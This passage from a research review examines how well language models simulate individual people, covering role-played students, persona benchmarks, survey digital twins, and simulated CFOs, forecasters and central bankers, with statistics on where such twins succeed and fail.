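This seems to reflect the model's own ability, but ability can't fully explain it, because the same prompts produced scores near 50% on a set of Chinese third-grade math questions, where the real students averaged 83%. The role-played students scored too high in one case and too low in the other, and in both they hardly differed from one another. Their scores depended much more on the model and the prompt than on the student being played.

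Jiang and colleagues got much closer by having the model predict the student's answer in the third person. This lets the model use knowledge it would have to suppress when playing the student. Suppose a student walks 300 meters at 10 meters a minute and returns at 15. The trip covers 600 meters in 50 minutes, so the average speed is 12 meters a minute. A model that can work this out can also predict that a weaker student might simply average 10 and 15 and answer 12.5.

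With this method, simulated scores for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of students in Brazil were 15%, 39% and 68%, compared with real scores of 22%, 39% and 61%. When the researchers removed the step in which the model predicted what the student would understand and where they would go wrong, the average simulated score rose from 38% to 80%, so writing about the student in the third person wasn't enough by itself.

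The method also reproduced more of the students' actual mistakes. In two sets of real tutoring conversations, it made the same kind of error as the student in 32% and 57% of the turns where the student made one, compared with 17% and 11% for the best role-playing method. This suggests imitating an expert by asking the model what the expert would conclude and where they would go wrong, instead of telling it to be the expert.

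Role-play can still be informative about groups. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play classrooms of students at four levels of ability and answer 631 math questions. The simulated success rates correlated with those of real students at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Questions that real students found hard therefore tended to be hard for the simulated class too, but the correlations don't show that the class had the right average score or that any simulated student resembled a real one.

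Models that were worse at math were often better at simulating classrooms. Gemma-2-9B answered 72% of the questions correctly on its own, and its simulated grade 12 reached a correlation of 0.74. Qwen2.5-32B answered 93% correctly and reached 0.51. Math ability can't fully explain the results, though, since Llama-3-8B answered 81% correctly and reached only 0.44.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models and model settings to estimate the difficulty of test questions directly. The estimates correlated with real difficulty at only 0.28 on average. Individual student personas had inconsistent effects, but averaging the estimates across all personas raised the average correlation to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47.

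### Playing a particular person

A prompt that contains only a name relies on the model's training data about that person. This can fail even for well-known experts. Kassis found that personas written from a model's memory misstated the experts' documented positions. For a private person, the prompt has to supply the information.

*TwinVoice*, an October 2025 benchmark by Du and colleagues, tests this with real people and fictional characters. Each prompt contains typically 15 to 30 examples of what the person has written or said, followed by a new situation. The tests use 2,000 replies on a Chinese social network, 2,500 Telegram messages and 1,187 lines spoken by characters in eight novels.

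Of the benchmark's three voice capabilities and three thought capabilities, models scored best on word choice (voice) and consistent opinions (thought), and worst on tone (voice) and memory (thought). If persona prompts reproduced voice but not thought, all three voice scores should have been higher than the thought scores.

The exact ranking is uncertain. Du and colleagues name sentence structure and memory as the weak points in their abstract, tone and memory in their results, and memory and stable opinions in their conclusion, so only memory appears in all three. The capability scores also don't measure separate skills, because annotators could give one test item several labels, one for each capability it called for.

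The models were much better at recognizing a person's reply than at writing one. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the real reply out of four options 76.2% of the time. When Claude wrote its own reply, GPT-5 judged which of the four options that reply most resembled, and chose the real one 47.9% of the time. GPT-5 scored 71.2% and 48.5% on the same two tests. Random guessing would give 25% on either.

The high recognition scores came partly from the novels. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the right line from a novel 90.2% of the time but the right social-media reply only 53.9%. The novels are freely available online, so they were probably in the models' training data. Language models also wrote the wrong options for the novels, which may have made the novelist's own line easier to spot.

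People found the social-media task hard too. On a sample of 50 items, three annotators averaged 64% and GPT-5 got 60%, a difference of two items. The annotators saw only the same short history as GPT-5, so their score measures how well a stranger can recognize someone from a few posts. A friend who knew how the person thinks might do much better.

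## Digital twins of survey respondents

Du and colleagues gave their models 15 to 30 examples of what a person had written or said. Survey researchers have supplied much more, including two-hour interviews and answers to more than 500 questions. They also ask many people the same question, so they can check whether a model predicts one person's answer or just the usual answer.

The earliest simulations modeled only groups. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of American survey respondents, creating what they called "silicon samples", and reported that it could reproduce how answers varied across demographic groups. Accuracy at the group level may be enough for a pollster, who needs only the right totals. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a tax, and a model predicts all 100 answers correctly. If someone shuffles the predictions among the 100 people, the predicted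 total is still 60, but only about 52 of the individual predictions are still correct.

### What the 85% figure means

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate 1,052 American adults individually. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. A language model then used the transcript to predict how that person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes.

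The first version of the study reported a score of 85% on these questions. This score is the model's accuracy divided by people's accuracy in matching their own answers two weeks later, so it does not mean that the model got 85% of the answers right. The division allows for people's inconsistency, but it also makes weak predictions look strong.

A 2026 revision, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures. The last column of the table divides them by 79.5%, the share of their own answers that people repeated.

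| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A program that gives everyone the most common answer scores 75% on this scale without any information about individuals. People's own consistency is 20.2 points higher. A model given demographic profiles scored 1.1 points above the program, while one given interviews and survey answers scored 13.5 points above it, closing about two thirds of the gap. This is good evidence that a model can pick up something about an individual, because Park and colleagues withheld the answers they were testing and dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

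People's way of speaking contributed very little to this accuracy. When a model first turned the interviews into bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the wording, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one tested question in ten, and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

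Knowing more about people did not help the model predict their decisions about money. Participants played five economic games for real payments, such as deciding how much to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with a demographic profile and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how people act on those values when there is something to gain.

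Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that simulates human behavior. They state that the study's design, data collection and first analyses came before the company's founding, and the revisions came after.

### The Columbia mega-study

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, published Twin-2K-500, a data set for building digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. In a first test, the twins predicted withheld answers with 71.7% accuracy. That was about 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers, which was therefore about 82%.

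Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University, then invited the same people back to answer new questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes and 1,784 participants. The team preregistered the studies, recording in advance which outcomes they would measure and the basic analysis. Topics included trust in hiring algorithms, willingness to share misinformation, luxury goods and online privacy. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with about 128,000 characters of one participant's earlier answers, which covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences.

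Accuracy measured how close the twin's answer was to the person's:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person it imitates answers 5 has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Peng and colleagues also correlated twins' and people's answers separately for each outcome. This correlation is high only if people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

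| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full set of answers instead of only the demographic facts raised accuracy by just 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). It raised the correlation to 0.197, which is still low. The 82% figure for people repeating their own answers gives a rough idea of what accuracy was possible, but it comes from the earlier Twin-2K-500 questions. The mega-study's participants answered the new questions only once.

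Peng and colleagues use two similar people to show how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. One rates their lack of control over life at 2 out of 7, and the other rates theirs at 4. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the twins given the full record show which person feels less in control.

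Other models available at the time didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several more recent models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations for single questions were below 0.30.

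### Five distortions

*Science Advances* published the mega-study in 2026. It names five distortions: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of a model with no personal information and by 0.252 from those of the people they represented. They were even closer, at 0.132, to the answers of twins built only from demographic facts, which is the evidence for stereotyping. The news release on Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes this as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one.

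These distances make the twins look slightly worse than they were. People's answers contain some random variation that no twin can predict, so even an ideal twin's answers would differ somewhat from those of the person it imitates. This variation doesn't limit how closely two versions of the same model can match each other.

The twins showed representation bias, meaning they were more accurate for some groups, including people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Their ideological biases were mostly optimistic. Compared with the respondents' own answers, the twins' answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive.

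Hyper-rationality means that the twins' answers showed too much knowledge and too few mistakes, much like those of the models that failed to play weak students. Zhang and Ma found clear examples in tests of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to be influenced by a number they have just seen. One model's twins gave the correct number of African countries, 54, in 99.95% of their answers, regardless of the number they had been shown. In a vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine because they would rather risk harm from doing nothing than from acting. Among five models' twins, refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.

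Twins could sometimes reproduce a human bias if it was already famous. In a well-known experiment on default options, they showed the usual preference for whatever happens if a person does nothing, but they did not show it in a new experiment that Peng and colleagues designed. The classic result was probably in the model's training data, so reproducing it is little evidence that the model can predict what people will do in an unfamiliar situation.

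Richer information reduced some of these problems in Park and colleagues' data. Simulations built from demographic profiles agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Adding interviews and survey answers lowered agreement with the generic simulation to 64% and raised agreement with the real person to 73%. It also removed about half of seven statistical distortions, including the lack of variation and the exaggeration of experimental effects, but did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games.

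### Splitting an answer into its parts

Toubia and colleagues' twins performed well by one measure, and Peng and colleagues' twins, built from the same records, performed poorly by another. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain the difference by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to the question. The person signal is the stable amount by which someone's answers are generally higher or lower than other people's. The person-by-item signal is whatever else is stable in their answer to this question, and noise is the part that would change if they answered again.

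Suppose Ana answers three questions on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Question | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a fuel tax | 40 | +5 | −20 | +5 | 30 |
| Trust in hiring algorithms | 30 | +5 | +25 | −10 | 50 |
| Interest in a news story | 55 | +5 | −5 | +5 | 60 |

A program that predicts the item mean for everyone is off by 10, 20 and 5 points on Ana's answers. Its average accuracy is about 88%, although it has no information about her. It would not detect that she dislikes the fuel tax and trusts hiring algorithms more than most people do.

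A referee's scores for papers would split the same way. The item mean is how well a paper does with referees in general, the person signal is how harsh this referee is, and the person-by-item signal is how this referee's view of this paper differs from what the other two predict. An imitation without the person-by-item signal would score papers like a typical referee who is as harsh as this one.

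Nobody can tell from a single answer how much of it is noise. Twin-2K-500 helps because participants answered some questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues took 49 of these questions, subtracted the item means and measured how much of the remaining variation appeared on both occasions. They express each part as a share of the variance, the average squared deviation from the item mean:

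stable share = (person + person-by-item) / (person + person-by-item + noise) = (6.4 + 54.8) / 100 = 61.2%

If the noise is unpredictable, no predictor can explain more than 61.2% of the variance. The person-by-item signal accounts for 54.8 of those percentage points, about 8.5 times as much as the person signal. Most of the stable differences between people's answers therefore depend on the question.

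### How much the twins recover

The next table shows how much of each stable part Toubia and colleagues' twins recovered, and how much people's own earlier answers to the same questions did.

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by twins | Recovered by earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

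Earlier answers recover only 58% of the person-by-item signal because they also contain noise. About 37.5 of the 38.8 points of noise affect single questions, so an earlier answer should recover about 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, close to the measured 58%. Noise affects the person signal less because much of it cancels out over many questions.

The comparison is uneven because the twins did not have those earlier answers, but it shows that people have stable views on these questions and that the twins mostly failed to predict them. A person's earlier answer to the same question captured nearly six times as much of their specific view as the twin did using their answers to hundreds of other questions.

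The twins did recover real differences between people. In the mega-study, their predictions explained 4.44% of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person with someone else's twin, in 10,000 random arrangements, the predictions never explained more than 0.036%.

Even so, the twins were less accurate than a program that predicts each person's answer to an item as the mean of other participants' answers. The same was true in all four data sets that Ahn and colleagues tested, including those for the simulated voters from 2023 and for a model trained on social science experiments. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and its definition varies between rows.

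| Data | Model | Item mean for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Argyle and colleagues' voters | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 experiments not used in training | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The twins' predictions can be worse than predictions made with no information about the person, because the twins adjusted their answers to each person too much for how little they could predict. In the mega-study, 4.44% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. With a correlation that low, squared error is smallest when predictions vary about 21% as much as real answers do. The twins' predictions typically varied 63% as much, which is too little to resemble real people's answers but enough that the personal adjustments added more error than they removed.

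Few earlier studies could have detected this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that supported using models in place of human respondents. Thirty-five checked only average answers or something similar, 11 checked the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions. None of those six compared the model with the item mean.

Ahn and colleagues used the twins' records to train a ridge regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict people's deviations. Unlike the twins, the formula could learn from other people's answers to the question. It explained 15.35% of the variance in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28% for the twins. The records therefore contained some of the signal that the twins missed, but the formula was still far below the 61.2% limit. A better formula might explain more, but much of what makes someone's answer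 distinctive may not be in the records.

### More realistic answers, less accurate twins

Fine-tuning seems like an obvious way to make twins less uniform. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' Twin-2K-500 answers and tested it on the mega-study's new questions. Ahn and colleagues compared it with the original model:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
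| Spread of answers, compared with people's | 63% | 93% |
| Person-by-item signal recovered | 4.31 points | 1.71 points |
| Average error in the item mean | 8.6 points | 20.3 points |

The answers now varied almost as much as real people's, but they revealed less than half as much about each person's specific views. Greater variety helps only if the right people's answers move in the right direction. If the added variety were random, widening the predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread would multiply the recovered signal, which is a squared correlation, by (63/93)², or 0.46. That would reduce 4.31 points to about 2.0, close to the 1.71 that Ahn and colleagues found. This calculation is rough because the spreads are medians over many questions, but it suggests that most of the added variety was unrelated to the people the twins represented.

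The added variety probably didn't come from random sampling, because both models ran with their randomness setting at zero. The fine-tuned model may have reacted more strongly to details in people's records, but mostly in the wrong way.

Zhang and Ma got a similar result without any training. They adjusted the twins' answers to personality questions so that the distribution of answers to each question matched that of real people. This consistently lowered the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented. A researcher who judged the twins by how human their answers looked as a group would therefore have preferred the versions that represented individuals less accurately.

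The fine-tuning result has some weaknesses. Peng and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, and its item means became much less accurate, so the training may have damaged the model more generally. In Twin-2K-500, a different fine-tuned model recovered only 0.52 points of the person-by-item signal, compared with 5.67 before training. This drop is hard to explain because the developers did not report which participants they trained the model on or exactly how they trained it.

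Park and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions, then had it predict other participants' answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Claude Opus 5.5 achieved without such training. A copy trained only on demographic profiles reached 62.2%, so the gain depended on detailed information about each person.

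The results may differ because Park and colleagues tested new people on familiar questions, while the mega-study tested new questions. Another comparison by Ahn and colleagues supports this. A model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments explained 7.57% of the variance in people's deviations in those experiments, but only 0.73% in 40 experiments it had not trained on. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, explained 1.50% in the first set and 1.77% in the second. Predicting an expert's opinion on a new case also means predicting an answer to a new question, which fine-tuning did not improve here.

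### Where twins do better

The comparison with item means is a demanding test for twins in one respect, because researchers can calculate an item mean only after real people have answered the question, while a twin can answer a question that nobody has asked before. Peng and colleagues measured this advantage by training XGBoost, a standard prediction program, separately on each outcome. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation with individuals' answers, and from about 75 to match their accuracy.

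XGBoost's results also suggest that the mega-study's questions were hard to predict. Its average correlation stayed below 0.29, even though it had the same personal records as the twins and was trained on 650 people's answers to each question. The twins' 0.2 looks less disappointing when compared with that figure instead of a perfect 1.

Twins were less useful for estimating what people think on average. Their average answer missed the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about 10 people. Researchers can correct such errors by collecting some human answers, but *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out that this correction can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack. Its tests included questions about how supporters of one party think the other party sees them, which knowing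 someone's party should help predict. Newer models and richer information improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to survey.

Twins do much better when their records contain something closely related to the question. In Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues separated ten questions about participants' own support for government policies from 29 questions on unrelated tasks. The person-by-item signal made up a similar share of the variance in both sets, 55.7% for the policy questions and 49.7% for the others. The twins recovered 13.4 points of it, roughly a quarter, on the policy questions, but only 0.4 points on the others. Someone's party and ideology are far more informative about which policies they support than about how they would answer a probability puzzle.

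This advantage may not extend to politics in general. In the mega-study, twins' answers correlated less with those of the people they represented on political outcomes than on others. These political outcomes were more varied than a list of policies to support or oppose, and included, for example, opinions of people who donate to both parties. Knowing someone's ideology may help less with that kind of question.

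Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report some of the best results for individual twins. They gave small open models up to 766 facts about each of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best average correlation was 0.59, about three times the mega-study's. Personal information raised one model's accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in the mega-study.

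Kinzinger and Hartmann drew their 183 test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the background information. They removed near-duplicates, but a question about someone's job or housing could still be closely related to facts in the prompt. The mega-study's questions were about new situations, where answers are harder to predict.

More information also helps less if it isn't relevant to the prediction. When Zhang and Ma had digital twins predict people's answers to a personality test, a selection of relevant facts about each person worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographic facts alone did worse. An expert's twin might therefore benefit more from a few of the expert's decisions on similar cases than from a long interview about the expert's life.

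### Opinions and expert reasoning

These studies mostly measured opinions, preferences and habits rather than expert reasoning. A question about how much someone trusts a hiring algorithm has no correct answer, and the person may never have thought about it. A doctor's diagnosis, by contrast, should follow from the patient's symptoms and test results, and later events may show that it was wrong. Twins' failure to predict such survey answers therefore does not show that they would fail to predict expert judgments.

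Expert judgment could be easier to predict in one way, because a model can read the same evidence as the expert. If a paper has a fatal flaw, a capable model can find it and recommend rejection without any information about the referee. In Ahn and colleagues' terms, it would be predicting the item mean, which here reflects much of the profession's shared expertise.

Imitation would be difficult when experts disagree, because predicting one referee's dissent would require the person-by-item signal. Survey twins recovered little of that signal when their records were not closely related to the question. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more useful as advisors than as copies, because they tend to be more rational and better informed than the people they imitate.

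Digital twins of professionals, such as chief financial officers, allow a more direct test because researchers can compare each twin's forecasts with the professional's own and with what happened.

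## Digital twins of chief financial officers

A chief financial officer (CFO) oversees a company's money and helps plan its spending, so economists pay attention to what CFOs expect. Duke University surveys them every quarter, since 2020 together with two Federal Reserve banks. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) used this survey in *CFOs Meet LLMs* to test digital twins of named professionals. They took 6,075 answers that CFOs of public companies gave from 2002 to 2025. For each answer, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play the CFO of that company on that date and answer the same question.

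The main question was how optimistic the CFO felt about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The twin could reply only with a number, so it couldn't do better by sounding like the CFO. Graham and colleagues compared the number with what the CFO had said, not with how the economy later performed, so the study measures the twin's fidelity to the CFO rather than its competence.

### What the model was told

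The instructions told the model to use only information available by the day the survey went out. They also listed things to consider, including the company's past revenue, analysts' forecasts, conditions in its industry and the wider economy. A profile followed, with up to 12 details such as the CFO's name and job title, the company's name, industry, revenue and number of employees, and its share of foreign sales. The model could also search the web.

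If the CFO had taken part before, the prompt listed up to 12 of their answers from the previous three years, the average of those answers, and the model's forecasts for them at the time. The model was to treat this history as a strong guide to how the person used the scale, and to depart from it only if newer information clearly supported a different answer.

A sample prompt dated February 2024 gives one CFO's scores from 2023 as 55, 58 and 60. Anyone could guess from these numbers that the next score would be around 60, without knowing anything about the company.

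The researchers ran every prompt three times and averaged the replies, which typically differed by only about 2 points.

### Whether the model already knew the answers

GPT-5.4 was trained on text written long after most of these surveys, including text about the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. The cutoff was only an instruction to ignore later information. To check whether the model followed it, Graham and colleagues looked at the early 2020 survey, which had a cutoff of February 14, a few weeks before the pandemic hit the US economy. Neither the twins' answers nor the real CFOs' were less optimistic than in the previous quarters.

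This evidence is reassuring but fairly weak. It covers a single quarter, and for CFOs with earlier answers, the prompt told the model to stay close to them, which alone would have kept many scores steady. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out indirect contamination from later events.

The researchers have a better argument that the model couldn't have looked up an individual CFO's score. The survey never publishes individual answers, and Duke's agreement with OpenAI prohibits the company from training on the data the researchers submitted. But Duke publishes quarterly reports on the survey, so the model may have known roughly how optimistic CFOs were on average. Differences between CFOs in the same quarter are therefore cleaner evidence than changes in the average.

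### How much the earlier answers helped

Across all 6,075 responses, the twins' scores explained 27% of the variation in the CFOs' answers, a correlation of 0.52. The result depended heavily on how many of the CFO's earlier answers the prompt contained.

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Responses | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,237 | 10% |
| 1 to 3 | 2,236 | 33% |
| More than 3 | 1,602 | 49% |

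These rows cover different groups of responses, and CFOs who keep answering surveys might be more predictable. Graham and colleagues therefore took a fixed set of 3,594 responses and regenerated the forecasts with parts of the prompt removed.

| Information in the prompt | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile | 9.5% |
| Web search | 9.5% |
| Company profile and web search | 9.6% |
| Earlier answers | 30.8% |
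| Earlier answers and company profile | 35.7% |
| All three | 37.5% |

The earlier answers alone explained more than three times as much as the company profile and web search together. A model given a CFO's name and employer, with access to the company's earnings reports, still poorly predicted how optimistic the CFO would be.

The choice of model made little difference. Gemma 4, an open 31-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, explained 26% of the variation across all responses, even without web search.

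Without earlier answers, the twins mostly behaved like one generic CFO. Within a quarter, the scores of first-time respondents' twins varied only 26% as much as the respondents' own answers, compared with 90% for twins given earlier answers. But the scores of the twins without earlier answers changed a good deal from one quarter to another. The model seems to have been rating the state of the economy, which is close to predicting the average answer to each question.

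### How close the scores were

The share of variation explained overstates the twins' accuracy because it measures how well their scores would predict the CFOs' answers after the best straight-line correction, which can't be calculated without those answers. When one twin's score was 10 points higher than another's, its CFO's answer was only 5.7 points higher on average, so the uncorrected scores exaggerated the differences between CFOs.

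The twins' root-mean-square error before correction was about 17.0 points, calculated from the averages and spreads that Graham and colleagues report. Predicting the overall CFO average of 60.1 for everyone would give an error of 17.6 points, so the twins were barely more accurate than that.

The twins needed a CFO's earlier answers to predict better than a constant. For responses from CFOs with no earlier answers, the twins' average squared error was at least 20% larger than the error from predicting that group's average every time. For responses from CFOs with more than three earlier answers, it was up to 44% smaller.

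The model may have done little more than average the earlier answers. Graham and colleagues tested the simpler possibility that it was repeating the latest one. In 1,980 responses from CFOs who had also answered the previous survey, the twin's score still helped predict the new answer after they controlled for the previous one.

But the prompt contained up to 12 answers. Suppose a CFO answered 70, 72 and 68, and then 50 after a bad week. The average, 65, probably predicts the next answer better than 50 does, and calculating it takes no insight into the CFO. The paper doesn't compare the twins with such an average. A simple formula that used past ratings did at least as well as Ye and colleagues' twins, so an average might do as well here too.

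### What survives fixed effects

A twin could match many of a CFO's answers just by knowing which CFOs are generally cheerful and which quarters were bad for everyone. Economists remove such differences with fixed effects, which means studying only how far each answer departs from the average for its company or quarter. In 97% of the companies, only one named person answered throughout the period, so a company's average is nearly always one CFO's average.

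Suppose the CFO of company A answers 80 in spring and 70 in autumn, while the CFO of company B answers 50 and 30. Company fixed effects remove the usual difference in optimism between the two CFOs, which leaves a fall of 10 points at A and 20 at B. Quarter fixed effects then remove the average fall of 15 points, leaving only the differences from that average: A's fall was 5 points smaller and B's was 5 points larger. To predict these differences, a twin needs some information about how each CFO's view was changing.

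The next table shows how much higher a CFO's answer was, on average, when the twin's score was 10 points higher.

| Averages removed | Difference in the CFO's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 points |
| Each company's | 4.3 points |
| Each quarter's | 5.8 points |
| Both | 2.8 points |

Removing both sets of averages halves the relationship, but it is still far too strong to be chance (t = 6.7). It remains when the researchers also account for the CFO's previous answer, though the estimate is much less certain (t = 2.3). The twins evidently carried some information about when a particular CFO would become more or less optimistic than usual, compared with other CFOs. This resembles the person-by-item signal that survey twins mostly missed, except that it varies by quarter instead of by question.

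Graham and colleagues note that the analysis with both company and quarter fixed effects explains nearly half of the variation in optimism. Much of that must come from the company and quarter averages, and the paper doesn't report how much those averages explain without the twins. An average of a CFO's recent answers might also partly pass this test. If a CFO grows gloomier over several years, their recent average falls too, and a model that follows it will appear to track the change.

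### The CFO's own company

The researchers also tested the twins on two questions about the CFO's own company. The twins' answers explained 24% of the variation in optimism about its financial prospects, about the same as for the economy, but only 7% of the variation in expected revenue growth over the next 12 months. With both fixed effects, the relationship for revenue growth could plausibly be chance (t = 1.7). Among CFOs who had answered in two surveys in a row, it was not statistically significant even without fixed effects.

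Graham and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the volatility of revenue forecasts. They also list a general limit on their method, which is that CFOs know things the model can't find, such as pending orders and internal cost pressures.

Of the three questions, the one about revenue growth comes closest to testing professional judgment. To answer it, a CFO has to weigh orders, prices and capacity and estimate a figure that the company can later check. An optimism score has no units and partly reflects how each person uses the scale. Three or four earlier scores reveal how a CFO uses the scale, but much less about how they would weigh a new contract.

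The study therefore shows that a model can predict a professional's answer to a question they have answered several times before. The survey twins in the Columbia mega-study, which had only a person's answers to other questions, did much worse. Graham and colleagues do not claim that the model reasons as the executive does. They also expect the twins to get worse if CFOs stop answering the survey, because the method needs recent human answers.

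The CFOs' average optimism was easier to predict than any individual CFO's. Across 93 quarters, the twins' average explained about 72% of the movement in the CFOs' average, while a consumer sentiment index and growth forecasts from a panel of economists together explained 32%. But the twins had an advantage over those two measures, because many of the prompts contained the CFOs' own recent answers.

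### Simulated economic forecasters

An earlier study, *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4o mini play the economists on that panel, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys every quarter. The researchers took participants' names from the bank's published acknowledgments and collected their education, job titles, employers and countries of origin from public sources. Each prompt contained these details, the latest economic data for the date in question and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter.

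The survey publishes individual forecasts without names, so Hansen and colleagues could compare the simulated economists with the real ones only as groups, not individually. The medians were often close, especially for unemployment and economic output, but the spread and shape of the forecasts often differed.

The simulated panel was often more accurate than the human one. For output and unemployment, its forecasts were closer to the truth in 63% to 81% of the surveys. The personal details contributed little to its accuracy. When the researchers removed them, errors for output rose by 4% to 15%, and for most variables the change could have been chance. Removing the current data as well raised the increase to between 8% and 37%, and also removing the panel's previous forecasts raised it to between 53% and 757%. As in the CFO study, past human answers improved accuracy far more than biography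 did, but here they were the group's answers, so they couldn't make any simulated economist resemble a particular person.

In the years before 2015, when US interest rates were close to zero, the simulated panel was more accurate than the human forecasters because it did not reproduce their mistake. The human forecasters kept predicting that short-term rates would rise within a year. The simulated panel predicted that rates would stay near zero, and rates stayed there until 2015.

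Hindsight may explain some of that success, since GPT-4o mini's training data ran to October 2023. Hansen and colleagues tested for this by asking the model to recall past economic figures, and it did very badly. For output, its errors were 38 times as large as when it forecast the current quarter from data. But a model that can't reproduce the exact interest rate in 2013 can still contain the information that rates stayed low for years. In 2024, after the training data ended, the median human forecast was often more accurate than the model's, although a few quarters of data are not enough to settle the question.

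### Simulated central bankers

Decisions are a firmer test than opinions because someone had to commit to them. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The researchers gave GPT-4o a biography of each of the 12 voting members, the economic data available at the time, and the rate and statement from the previous meeting. The simulated members formed opinions, discussed them in two rounds and voted.

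The simulation correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, cut or hold the rate at 91% of 218 real meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Always predicting no change would have been right 66% of the time. At the 74 meetings where the rate changed, the simulation's average error was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for predicting no change.

When asked directly, GPT-4o could state the outcome of 97% of the meetings, so its accuracy could have come from memory. Kazinnik and Sinclair found almost the same average error for meetings after its training data ended (0.091 points) as for those before (0.082), which suggests that memory wasn't the main source of accuracy, though there were only 22 later meetings. Two of the forecasts they recorded in advance have since been resolved. They were for a cut in April 2026 and an increase in June, but the committee held the rate both times.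 A revised version got both right, but only after the results were known.

The discussion did not improve accuracy. Replacing it with a formula that combined the same members' initial opinions gave an average error of 0.075 points, slightly lower than the full simulation's 0.083. A realistic debate between simulated officials is therefore not evidence that their decision will be better.

Kazinnik and Sinclair checked the committee's decisions but not its members' individual votes, so a simulation could score well while getting many of those votes wrong. They also set the threshold for dissent to match the historical rate, so the number of dissenting votes isn't evidence of fidelity either.

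### Simulated judges

Courts are a better place to test individuals, because judges sign their opinions and differ in how they rule. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained each prediction program on one French appeal judge's past child-custody rulings and found stable patterns that did not carry over to other judges.

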